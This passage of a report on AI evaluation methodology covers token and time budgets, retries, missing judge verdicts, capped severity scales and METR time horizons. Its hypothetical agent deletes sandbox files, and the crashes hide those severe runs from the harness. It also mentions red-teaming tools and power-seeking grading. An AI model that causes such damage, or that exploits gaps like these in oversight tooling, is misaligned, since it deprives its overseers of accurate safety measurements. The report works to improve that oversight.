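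The gains also depend on how the tests treat multiple answers. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per run and counted a run as successful if any of them was correct. In half the runs, the harness told the model whether each answer was right. The average gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. A user who doesn't know the right answer would have to choose among the model's answers, so some of the gain would disappear in ordinary use. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems and varied greatly between models.

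The study also included AISI's earlier data on ten models and 71 short hacking tasks. All ten models were still improving when they reached 50 million tokens, so their measured success rates are lower bounds. The data don't show where the rates would level off.

An agent with a fixed token budget runs out first on the tasks that take people longest. For 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any observed agent had used to solve each task with the time a skilled person needs for it. The number of tokens rose roughly in proportion to the human time, though with a lot of variation. One simulated network attack, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

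Token budgets are particularly important for estimates of how long a task AI can handle, such as METR's time horizons. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time on short hacking tasks. For the best models in its analysis, raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens increased this estimate from about 2 hours to 14. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget. The 14-hour figure is rough because it exceeds the length of the longest task in the set, which takes 12 hours. AISI also found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on the longest tasks almost every time even with 2.5 million tokens, so the length of the tasks limited the estimates for these two models more than the budget did.

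### Time limits and the speed of an agent

Limits on clock time can affect results as much as limits on tokens. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the command-line benchmark, had run out of time. The share was 68% for agents using Claude Code, which lets Anthropic's models work on a computer, and 18% for those using Google's Gemini CLI.

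The researchers then gave some agents up to 32 times as long. At the normal limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's own agent software, Codex, than with a simpler alternative, Terminus-2. Extra time closed this gap, and reduced the gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini from 30 points to 5. A reader of the original scores could have concluded that the model solved harder problems with Codex, when it mainly solved problems faster.

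With the longest limits, most of the models rarely timed out but still failed some tasks. Extra time therefore separates failures caused by the time limit from other failures, which look the same in the original results. Speed may also be worth measuring, especially for an agent that has to respond to a cyberattack, but then the score should be labelled as a measure of speed.

The people who wrote Terminal-Bench's tasks based the original limits on their own use of time and memory. Some limits were so tight that even the official solution could exceed them. Buchanan and colleagues set the limits for such tasks to at least 1.5 times what the official solution and its tests need. This makes every task possible, but an agent that has to explore before it finds the solution may need much more.

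Terminal-Bench 4.0 ran its tasks with very generous resources and then set limits that do not change the scores. This takes more resources at the start, but the limits are based on measurement instead of a guess. They will need checking again when models learn to use more time.

AISI describes another way to choose a budget, which Irregular proposed. An evaluator divides the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes, and looks for the budget at which this cost per success is lowest. This helps to show whether an attack is economically realistic, but it can set the budget too low to reveal what a model can do. If a $2 run succeeds 20% of the time and a longer $10 run succeeds 30% of the time, each success costs $10 with the shorter run and about $33 with the longer one. The evaluator would choose the shorter run and miss the extra 10 percentage points of success, even though an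 attacker with an important target might gladly pay $33.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators report a result as a lower bound when success is still rising at the largest budget. It also recommends publishing the limits on turns, tokens, attempts, time and cost. Readers could then see that the 40% in the earlier example came from a particular budget, though they would also need the number of unfinished runs to know how much the budget affected the result.

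### Caps on the length of one answer

Harnesses also cap the length of each response, separately from any budget for the whole run. The cap applies even to simple tests with one question and one answer. A response that reaches it is cut off, often mid-sentence. If the answer was going to come at the end, the parser finds no answer and may mark the response wrong.

Token caps that worked well for older models can be far too low for reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. A sample configuration in NVIDIA's *LM Harness Evaluation Type* allows 256 tokens for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. NVIDIA's *Evaluation of Reasoning Models* allows 32,768 tokens, 128 times as many, in its example for a test with reasoning switched on, and 1,024 in its example for a simpler test with reasoning switched off. These are examples for different tests and not general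 defaults, but if someone reused the first configuration for a reasoning model, the scores would probably reflect little except the cap.

The effect on the score also depends on how the model returns its reasoning. Some systems return the reasoning and the final answer in separate fields. If the cap cuts off the reasoning, the answer field is empty, and NVIDIA warns that some benchmarks then produce an error. The same unfinished response can therefore count as a wrong answer in one setup and be missing from the results in another.

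Caps can also differ between benchmarks within one harness. In lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source program, the developers raised the cap for a group of mathematics benchmarks called HRM8K to 2,048 tokens, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of lm-eval*. Scores from before and after such a change aren't strictly comparable, even if the model and the questions are the same. lm-evaluation-harness' *Common Pitfalls and Troubleshooting* lists four things to check when a score looks wrong, including the prompt and the filter that extracts the answer, but not the length cap.

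A proposed change to evalchemy, a harness that uses parts of lm-evaluation-harness, illustrates the choice between a crash and a silent limit. A model can handle only a certain number of tokens at once, its context window, which has to hold both the prompt and the answer. If a user asked for an answer that was too long for the window, the software that ran the model shortened the prompt to make room. Sometimes nothing was left of the prompt, and the evaluation crashed. Ali-Elganzory (2026), in *Fix vLLM crash when max_gen_toks exceeds model context window*, proposed lowering the cap automatically to

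$$\text{cap} = \min\bigl(\text{requested},\ \max(1,\ \text{window} - \text{prompt} - 16)\bigr),$$

where the 16 tokens are a safety margin. With a window of 4,096 tokens, a prompt of 600 and a request for 32,768, the model may write 3,480 tokens. The evaluation now runs to the end and writes a warning in its log.

This lets evaluations run that would otherwise crash, and a model with a small context window can't write 32,768 tokens anyway. But the crash made the problem obvious, whereas the new version produces a normal-looking score and puts the explanation in a log that few readers of the score will open. If the prompt alone fills the window, the formula sets the cap at one token. During the review, Ali-Elganzory suggested adding a warning for this case and letting the model produce its single token.

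An easy way to check whether a cap matters is to count the responses that reached it. NVIDIA's harness can count how many responses started reasoning and how many finished. In its example, 2,860 of 3,672 responses contained reasoning and all 2,860 finished, so the cap of 32,768 was high enough. If 500 of them had not finished, the score would have needed a range, as in the example with 200 attempts.

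### Errors, tolerances and retries

Inspect normally scores a sample that reaches a limit, but not one that ends in an error. If it is set to tolerate errors in 10% of samples, an evaluation can finish successfully with up to that share missing from the average.

Missing samples can bias the average when the agent's own actions caused the errors, for example by filling the computer's memory. A network failure affects easy and hard tasks alike, so losing those samples only makes the result less precise.

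Anthropic measured the effect of memory errors on Terminal-Bench 2.0. When its system shut down any container (the agent's isolated environment) that exceeded the task's recommended resources, 5.8% of attempts ended in an infrastructure error. Tripling the allowance reduced the errors to 2.1% but hardly changed the success rate, because most of the agents that crashed weren't on the way to a correct solution. With no cap on resources, errors fell to 0.5% and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher than under the strictest rule. Part of that gain came from agents that could now use memory-hungry methods, such as installing large software packages. A memory limit can therefore hide ability just as a token limit can, although the resulting failures are recorded as technical faults.

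Harnesses can also retry a sample after an error. The UK AI Security Institute warns that retries can distort results, because an agent gets more chances on the inputs that make it crash. Suppose that on each attempt an agent succeeds with probability 0.3, gives a wrong answer with probability 0.2 and crashes with probability 0.5. A user would get a correct result 30% of the time. If the harness leaves out the crashes, the reported success rate is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 60%.

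Retries don't change that 60%, but they make the missing samples much harder to notice:

| Retries allowed | Samples still without a score | Reported success rate | Within a 10% tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% | No |
| 1 | 25% | 60% | No |
| 2 | 12.5% | 60% | No |
| 3 | 6.25% | 60% | Yes |

With three retries, an agent that crashes half the time passes a rule intended to stop evaluations with too many errors, because the rule counts only samples that still have an error after the last retry. Inspect records the earlier errors with each sample, but users themselves have to compare the results of retried samples with those of the others, as AISI advises.

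The harness itself can crash too. Inspect keeps a temporary database from which users can recover completed samples for three days. It normally counts samples that were still running as errors and runs them again on a later retry. If the same samples hang every time, the retries can go on forever, so users may choose to accept them as errors. Inspect then marks the evaluation as a success if every other sample has finished. Users can set a maximum number of accepted errors, which prevents one failure of a model service from removing most of a test's samples unnoticed. But a few missing samples would stay below the maximum, and they could be the most important ones if they are missing because the agent did something extraordinary.

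### A severe event that crashes the sandbox

Suppose a test runs an agent 1,000 times to see whether it ever does something severely harmful. In eight runs it does, by deleting files that the sandbox (the isolated test computer) needs to work. The sandbox crashes before the scorer can examine it. The other 992 runs are harmless.

Severe behaviour occurs in 8 of these 1,000 runs, a true rate of 0.8%. Those same 8 runs end in errors, so the error rate is also 0.8%. This is far below a tolerance of 10%, so the evaluation finishes normally and the harness reports no severe behaviour in 992 scored runs.

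An analyst who knows that zero events do not prove a zero rate would calculate an upper bound. If the rate were $p$, the chance of seeing no events in 992 runs would be $(1-p)^{992}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives a one-sided 95% bound of

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/992} \approx 0.0030,$$

or 0.3%. The true rate is more than twice as high. In fact, the analyst could say with great confidence that it isn't 0.8%, because at that rate 992 harmless runs in a row would occur only about once in 2,900 tests. The calculation treats the 992 as a random selection of all runs, but the crash removed precisely the runs that would have changed the answer.

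A better statistical formula wouldn't solve this. AISI's *Scoring Metrics* recommends the Wilson interval for rates near zero, and it is better here than Inspect's standard interval, which would run from 0% to 0%. But the Wilson interval's upper end is 0.39%, still only half the true rate.

Three common ways to handle the crashed runs give practically the same wrong answer.

| Treatment of the eight runs | Reported severe runs | One-sided 95% upper bound |
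|---|---|---|
| Leave them without a score | 0 of 992 | 0.30% |
| Run them again until they finish | 0 of 1,000 | 0.30% |
| Score them as ordinary failed tasks | 0 of 1,000 | 0.30% |
| Record them as severe | 8 of 1,000 | 1.4% |

Retrying crashed samples is arguably the worst way to handle them, because no sample is missing at the end. If severe behaviour is equally likely in every run, there is a 94% chance that all eight retries will be harmless. The crashes would keep recurring, and perhaps attract attention, only if particular tasks provoked the behaviour.

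Without knowing why the eight runs crashed, the analyst can report that between 0 and 8 of the 1,000 runs were severe, or 0% to 0.8%. That range describes only these runs and doesn't account for chance variation. If 100 runs had crashed and the tolerance had allowed it, the range would have been 0% to 10%, but the standard upper bound, calculated from the 900 scored runs, would have risen only from 0.30% to 0.33%.

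Inspect has an option to score samples after an error, using whatever state the agent had reached. This helps if the scorer is written to handle such crashes by reading the record of the agent's actions, which would contain the command that deleted the files. A scorer that has to inspect the sandbox would also fail, again leaving the sample with an error and no score. A scorer that checks only whether the agent completed its task would record "incorrect", as in the third row of the table.

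*InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate computer networks and other infrastructure, has a stricter rule. The harness retries attempts that fail before the agent starts work, but after that, any damage the agent does counts against it. If the agent wrecks the environment so badly that the scorer can't run, the harness doesn't retry the attempt, but reports it as "uncovered" and gives it zero points. A zero suits this benchmark because more points mean better work. In a test that counts severe events, a zero would indicate good behaviour, and only the label "uncovered" would show that something was wrong.

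### Missing verdicts

A run can also lose its score after the agent has finished. Under AISI's *Scoring Policy* for Inspect, the standard scorers mark the tested model's answer incorrect if it doesn't follow the required format. If the judge model's verdict is unreadable, the sample instead gets the value NaN ("not a number"), a standard code for a missing value, and Inspect leaves it out of the average.

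AISI illustrates this with four samples: one with a correct answer, one with an incorrect answer, one with a scoring error and one with an unreadable verdict. Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2, with two scored samples and one unscored. The error appears separately in that sample's record. If the error had occurred while the agent was working, and the user had chosen to score such samples, the incomplete work would probably have counted as incorrect and accuracy would have been 1/3.

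Leaving out unreadable verdicts is fairer to the tested model than counting its answers as wrong, since the mistake is the judge's. But leaving them out can still bias the result if judges have more trouble with unusual or disturbing answers. Inspect therefore reports how many samples have scores and how many don't, and it can attach a reason to each missing score. The standard reasons separate bad formatting, refusals and empty answers by the tested model from failures of the judge or the scorer. With these labels, an analyst can find and read every sample that the judge failed to grade.

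Inspect's count of unscored samples can miss failed verdicts when users run each sample several times. By default, Inspect averages the scores for each sample first and counts the missing ones afterwards, so a sample with one correct score and one unreadable verdict gets an average of 1.0 and counts as scored. If a test has 100 samples with five runs each, and the judge fails in four of the five runs for every sample, Inspect would report 100 scored samples and none unscored, although 400 of 500 verdicts are missing. The missing verdicts are still in the log for the individual runs.

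User-written scorers can create other gaps. According to AISI's *Custom Scorers*, a scorer can return nothing for a sample outside its scope, such as an essay question in a programming test, without increasing the unscored count. A programmer who uses the same method for an unreadable verdict would leave the sample out of both the scored and unscored counts. Inspect's default conversion also turns any word it doesn't recognise into zero. A scorer that returns "pass" for every correct answer would give a perfect model an accuracy of 0%, unless the programmer supplies a rule for converting "pass" into a number.

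### Reporting how many runs received a grade

Missing grades have changed the results of at least one prominent leaderboard. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) examined Princeton HAL's results for TAU-bench Airline, in which an agent changes flight bookings for a simulated customer. The benchmark grades a conversation only once it has formally ended. HAL's general-purpose agent often stopped after a closing message without triggering that ending, so the benchmark graded only 51% of its conversations, and the harness recorded the rest as failures. For an agent designed for the benchmark, it graded 98%.

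Liu graded the remaining conversations by replaying their recorded actions, without rerunning any model. On the 41 tasks that involve the airline's database, the general agent's success rate rose from 30% to 43%. The general agent had trailed the specialised agent by 13 points across the nine models that ran with both, and now matched it.

Much of the increase came from tasks where the correct outcome is an unchanged database, which an agent can achieve by doing nothing. The benchmark scores every agent this way, so the comparison between the two agents is fair, but it doesn't show that the general agent handled all of these customers well. On tasks that require a change to the database, its success rate rose only from 28% to 33%. HAL's maintainers confirmed the problem within five weeks and added a note to the leaderboard, but did not change the archived scores.

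Liu recommends printing the share of graded runs next to every score. A reader who saw "accuracy 30%, graded 51%" would have known at once that something was wrong. The practice seems rare. Liu cites an earlier audit of 50 research repositories, none of which reported how many runs had failed or been skipped.

*Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents can make programs run faster, shows that a benchmark can account for every run. It lists what happened to all 1,182 runs of its eight main agents. It scored 768 of them. Another 345 stopped because of failures in the model service, the infrastructure or an unclear cause, and the testers continued or replaced them. Four had no valid result from the scorer, and 65 were surplus. Running out of time or memory counts as the agent's own failure, and the agent doesn't get another run. The list includes one exception, a run that ran out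 of memory but received no score because the scorer's result was missing. One such run in more than a thousand hardly affects an average, but a reader looking for rare, severe failures would want to check its log.

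## Clipped scores and rating scales with a top value

A run that finishes and receives a grade can still lose most of the information about how severe its outcome was. Scoring software usually puts every result on a fixed scale. It may calculate a number and clip it, or tell a judge model which numbers to choose from:

```
score = min(max(raw, 0.0), 1.0)
prompt = "Rate the harm of this response from 1 (none) to 5 (severe)."
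```

The first line clips both 1.3 and 40 to 1.0, but the programmer can still log the raw values. With the prompt, the judge model never produces a number for how far a response goes beyond "severe", so someone has to read the response again to find out.

### What the top grade covers

PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source software for testing AI systems by attacking them, converts all its numeric scores to a range from 0 to 1. According to Microsoft's *Float-Scale Scorers*, a page of the manual, this makes scores from different sources directly comparable. The conversion is

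$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{value} - \text{min}}{\text{max} - \text{min}},$$

so a 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes 0.5.

The scores then fall in the same range, but equal scores can represent different amounts of harm. On PyRIT's misinformation scale, the top grade covers anything "entirely false or highly deceptive, with no basis in reality". In the manual's example, a one-line claim that a politician belongs to the Illuminati gets 1.0. A forged flood warning that sends thousands of people towards the water could not score any higher. On the scale for insecure code, a login function that lets attackers into a database also gets 1.0.

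In Petri, one model holds long conversations with the model under test, and a judge model grades the transcripts. Anthropic launched it in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current manual, lists 38 built-in dimensions, such as sycophancy, each scored from 1 to 10. Users can add their own. *Scorer*, a page of Petri's original manual, gives an example for power-seeking in which a 10 means "active power acquisition attempts". That description fits both an agent that keeps asking for an administrator password it doesn't need and one that takes over a company's network.

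Amazon's content filters return a "severity score" with six possible values from 0 to 1.0. According to AWS's *Score definitions*, it measures how closely a text matches the definition of the content the filter looks for. A score of 1.0 therefore means that the text is a clear case of that content, but not necessarily a serious one.

PyRIT raises an error for scores outside its range instead of clipping them, according to Microsoft's code reference, so a judge's answer of 6 on a five-point scale, which converts to 1.25, would be rejected. *Scorers*, the reference page for Petri's judge, gives a default maximum of 10 and three retries, but does not specify what happens to an 11. Scores above the maximum may be rare, since a judge model given the scale will presumably assign the top grade to anything worse than that grade describes.

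A wrong scale setting can distort scores more than a stray answer from the judge. PyRIT's general-purpose scorer is set to a scale of 0 to 100 by default. If a user's prompt specifies a scale of 1 to 10 and the default is left unchanged, the scorer converts a rating of 10, the worst possible, to 0.10, which is a valid score and causes no error.

Changing a scale also has side effects. PyRIT's prompt for rating scales used to instruct every judge to answer from 1 to 5. *FEAT* (2026), a code change by the developer jsong468, made the software read the lowest and highest grades from the file that defines the scale. Users can now add a grade of 6 for worse outcomes, but a 5 then converts to 0.8 instead of 1.0, so a rule that counts scores of at least 0.9 as failures now misses it. In Petri, users who raise the maximum must also rewrite the prompt and the dimension descriptions, which mention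 a scale of 1 to 10.

PyRIT by default gives the lowest score, 0.0, when a content filter blocks a response or an error leaves nothing to score. This makes sense for a blocked response, because the attack failed. But a timeout also gets 0.0, and only the written explanation stored with the score distinguishes the two. DefectDojo, a program that collects security findings, imports PyRIT's results and marks infrastructure errors as information only, because an attack that never finished provides no evidence about the target. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, a 2026 audit of judge models, counts such fallback rules as part of a judge's reliability.

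### Two outcomes that both score 5

Suppose testers run two AI agents 1,000 times each, and a judge model grades the damage in each run from 1 to 5, where 5 means "severe: $10,000 or more". Agent A causes 20 accidents that cost $10,000 each, and Agent B causes 10 that cost $10 million each. The other runs do no damage.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that score 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Cost of each | $10,000 | $10 million |
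| True expected cost per run | $200 | $100,000 |
| Estimate if a 5 counts as $10,000 | $200 | $100 |
| Estimate if a 5 counts as $3.34 million | $66,800 | $33,400 |

B looks twice as safe as A because it has half as many 5s, but its expected cost is 500 times higher. An analyst who assigns each 5 the lowest cost in that grade underestimates B's cost by a factor of 1,000. The last row uses the true average cost of all 30 accidents, which an analyst might know from insurance claims. This overestimates A's cost more than 300-fold and still makes B look safer.

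Changing the dollar value of a 5 would not correct the ranking, because 20 fives would still be worth more than 10 fives. The analyst needs information that the grades don't contain.

### How judge models use the numbers

Adding grades to a scale helps only if judge models use them, and they often use just a few. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, a 2026 study of grading in the Thai bar exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 graded essays on a scale with half-point steps. In a comparison with other graders, all 15 of its scores were either 3.5 or 7.5, while another grader's scores ranged from 4 to 10. Haiku's written comments were coherent legal analysis, so it seems to have understood the essays but sorted them into a low group and a high one.

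GPT-4 showed a milder form of this on ELITR-Bench, a set of questions about meetings. *Conversation-as-Data RAG*, a 2026 paper on searching meeting records, reports that GPT-4's scores from 1 to 10 separated only three levels of quality when compared with human scores, roughly 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10. The top level covered half the scale, so a reader could learn little more from a 10 than from a 6.

Scores can also bunch at the top and vary by chance. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had judge models score each response ten times, and the scores changed with the random seed. In each pair of responses, the preferred one often scored above 8 out of 10, but the rejected one scored only slightly lower, and ties were common. The judges rated quality, and ratings of harm may bunch elsewhere on the scale.

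*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes software from the research institute RAND that tests judge models. The software changes the layout, wording, length or content of a response and checks whether the judge gives the right score. On average, four judges gave the right score 65% and 70% of the time on two safety tests with mainly yes-or-no verdicts, but 48% of the time on student essays graded from 1 to 6. The researchers think the six-point scale is the likely reason for the difference.

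The figures don't establish this. Random guessing would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question but one time in six on the essays. The judges covered 30% and 41% of the distance from random guessing to a perfect score on the safety tests, and 37% on the essays. The tasks also differed in ways other than their scales, and most tests used only about ten responses.

When the software generated new essays for each grade, the judges were off by only 0.2 to 0.5 grades on average. After one change of layout, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was off by an average of 1.7 grades, which could turn a top grade into an ordinary one.

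PyRIT's developers also test their judges. After noticing problems in small experiments and real operations, they spent months collecting several hundred responses graded by people (Microsoft, 2026). Among the results in Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics*, a GPT-4o judge that rated violent content on a five-point scale was off by an average of 0.16 after conversion to a range from 0 to 1. In the example for software exploits, the average error was 0.34, more than a full grade, and Microsoft's guide classes that level of agreement with people as weak.

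Azure's content filter gave the same violence scores every time, but its average error of 0.24 was larger than the GPT-4o judge's. Repeating a measurement therefore tests only its consistency. The average error also doesn't show whether a judge is accurate at the top grade, because very few of the responses may have that grade.

*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the design of a scale, including its width, number of grades and boundaries, systematically affects the scores that judge models give. The effect was strongest in tasks that require a lot of judgement. Larger and stronger models were generally less sensitive to it.

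Changing a rating scale from 1–10 to 1–100 would probably add little information. It would not remove the cap either, because if the top score means "extremely harmful" on both scales, a 100 covers the same outcomes as a 10.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from the highest readings

Some statistical methods use only the most extreme readings, so a cap that changes very few values can ruin the result. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents such a method for forecasting behaviour that never appears in a test but can still appear in use. A test may contain 1,000 queries, while a widely used model answers billions.

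The method works as follows:

1. For each of $m$ test queries, estimate the elicitation probability $p$, the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour. Even a query that the model nearly always refuses may have a $p$ of 0.001.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, calculate $S$, the share of queries that score at least as high. It is $1/m$ for the highest score and $10/m$ for the tenth.
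4. Fit a straight line, $\ln S = a\psi + b$, through these ten points.
5. To forecast the highest probability among $n$ queries, set $S$ to $1/n$, solve for $\psi$ and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. The method assumes the Gumbel shape, for which $\ln S$ falls in a nearly straight line as $\psi$ rises.

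A probability can't exceed 1, but this natural bound does no harm because the conversion in step 2 stretches the scale near 1. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become scores of about 2.3, 4.6 and 6.9.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of the ten highest, gave forecasts that were too low in 72% of cases, so ordinary queries were apparently a poor guide to the most dangerous ones.

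Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, which the researchers could calculate directly. In a smaller and more realistic test, they sampled 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts of when the highest probability would exceed 0.5 were right 75% of the time.

The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about power-seeking and similar behaviour, where the queries were different instructions to the model. Its average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. In all these experiments, the larger set was at most about 1,000 times the size of the test and contained the same kind of queries, whereas real attackers change their queries when one approach fails.

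Sampling sets a floor on the estimates, since with 100 answers per query the smallest estimate above zero is 1%. A query with no hits gets an estimate of zero, which converts to minus infinity and can't go into the fit. For substances where fewer than ten queries had any hits, the researchers therefore sampled 500 answers per query. A programmer might instead replace each zero with a small constant, and the fit would run with no sign that it lacked ten real readings.

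To see how much caps and floors matter, suppose the highest elicitation probability rises to its square root each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If it is 1% among 1,000 queries, it is 10% among 10,000 and 32% among 100,000, which fits the method's assumption exactly. A tester has 1,000 queries, whose ten highest elicitation probabilities range from 1% down to 0.01%.

| What the software records | Top-ten readings changed | Forecast for 100,000 queries |
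|---|---|---|
| The true values | 0 | 32% |
| 0.1% for anything higher | 3 | 7.5% |
| 0.1% for anything lower | 7 | 15% |
| One in ten billion for anything below 0.1% | 7 | 98% |

The cap in the second row changes only three of the 1,000 readings, but it cuts the forecast by three quarters. It removes most of the difference between the highest readings, so the risk seems to grow much more slowly with the number of queries. A floor can make the forecast too high or too low, depending on the constant the programmer chose.

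The method forecasts how likely a behaviour is, not how severe it is. Applying the same idea to grades from a five-point scale would fail completely if the ten worst responses all scored 5, because ten identical scores give no slope to extend.

### Short scales with a longer reach

Short scales have advantages. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, a 2026 comparison across six benchmarks, found that judge models agreed most with people on a scale from 0 to 5 and least on one from 0 to 10. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* uses only 0, 1 and 2 because of the ELITR-Bench result. A fixed range also lets users set a simple threshold and compare one test with the next.

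Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* advises Petri's users to focus more on differences between runs than on the scores themselves, because a judge is reasonably consistent when its instructions stay the same. This works for most of the scale, but if both runs score 10, the maximum, their scores can't show whether one was worse.

These arguments support having few grades, but the top grade can still start at a high level of harm. A logarithmic scale, on which each grade covers outcomes many times larger than the one below, can distinguish between much larger harms with the same five grades. In the example of the two agents, the boundaries could be $100, $10,000, $1 million and $100 million, which would put A's accidents in grade 3 and B's in grade 4.

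An analyst could value each grade at the middle of its range on the logarithmic scale, which is $100,000 for grade 3 and $10 million for grade 4. The estimated cost per run would be $2,000 for A and $100,000 for B. A's figure is ten times too high, but the ranking is right. An error of one grade would now change the assigned value by a factor of about 100, so testers would need to check how often judges make such errors.

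The top grade can also have no upper limit, with the label "more than $100 million" and a rule that a person must estimate the cost of each case in it. Until someone has made that estimate, the software can record the cost as "at least $100 million". If the boundary is high enough, few cases will need this review.

A tool can record severity in a separate field without changing the original scale. PyRIT already stores Azure's severity from 0 to 7 beside the converted score. DefectDojo records PyRIT's numeric score but doesn't use it to set a finding's severity, because users configure PyRIT's scorers separately for each campaign. Petri's judge writes a short justification for every score above 1 and cites the relevant messages, so a reader can compare two transcripts that both scored 10. But a program that sorts thousands of transcripts by score would need the severity as a number, such as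 the estimated cost or the number of people affected.

Judge models would probably make large errors in such estimates, but even an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten can separate a $10,000 accident from a $10 million one. Testers could check the estimates the way Microsoft checks its scorers, if the human-graded examples include some extreme cases.

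## Measuring a model that is near the limit of the test

A tool can finish every run and keep every score but still miss an extreme result because none of its tasks is hard enough. Testers call a test saturated when results cluster at the top and no longer separate one model from another. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes a typical case, the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU. The best score rose from 43.9% in 2020 to about 90% in 2025. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly get above 93% without cheating, and the differences between leading models could be due to chance. The questions set the limit in such a test, and the designers fixed them before today's models existed.

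METR's time horizon saturates differently. The estimate can keep rising after the tasks have become too easy for the model, but it increasingly depends on the formula rather than the data.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, which measures task length by how long a human expert needs. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent works for 12 hours.

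Alexander Barry sets out the calculation in *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results*, a note for METR from March 2026. For a task that takes a human $t$ hours, the predicted chance of success is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the formula gives 50% whatever the slope. METR's software finds the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that make each model's results most probable. Some tasks belong to families of similar tasks, and the software gives each task a weight of one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated ones.

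METR also publishes an 80% horizon. Setting $p$ to 0.8 and solving for $t$ gives

$$t_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, its 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours with an illustrative slope of 0.6 and about 2.1 hours with a slope of 0.8. The table shows the rest of both curves.

| Time a human needs | Predicted success, slope 0.6 | Predicted success, slope 0.8 |
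|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.5% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 88% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 32% |
| 100 hours | 22% | 15% |

The flatter curve predicts more failures on easy tasks and more successes on hard ones. METR had no 100-hour tasks when it made the estimates discussed below, so it had no data that could contradict a figure like those in the last row.

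A model can also succeed far more often on some tasks near its 50% horizon than on others. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes by one of METR's estimates. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Where the tasks run out

These estimates come from a set of 228 tasks that METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced in January 2026. Only 31 of the tasks take a human 8 hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR had timed people on 5 of those 31 and relied on estimated times for the rest.

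This makes strong models hard to measure. For example, suppose a test has 20 tasks that each take 20 hours, and the slope is 0.8.

| True 50% horizon | Expected successes out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 16 hours | 9.1 |
| 160 hours | 16.8 |
| 1,600 hours | 19.4 |
| 16,000 hours | 19.9 |

The first tenfold increase adds almost eight successes, but the last adds only half of one. A single faulty task that nobody can solve would have a larger effect than that. If a model solved all 20, the fit would have no best estimate of the horizon, because a longer horizon would always make the results slightly more probable.

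Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, came close to this point. METR estimated its 50% horizon at about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 5.5 times the estimate and the bottom is a little under half of it, so the results were much better at ruling out a weak model than a very strong one. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed a reading of about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20.

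In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with its warning about readings above 16 hours. It gave the model's horizon as "at least" 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. "At least" is the correct way to report a censored value. The interval's upper end is lower than the 66 hours for Opus 4.6, even though Mythos Preview had the higher estimate. Both upper ends lie far beyond the longest task and depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve, so 55 hours is not a reliable maximum for what Mythos Preview could do.

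METR had known for months that it needed harder tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* noted that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took human contractors 8 hours or less, and called for much longer ones. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so according to Lee, one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Three attempts at each of 30 such tasks would cost $720,000, and many of the programmers would have to leave their jobs for a month to take part.

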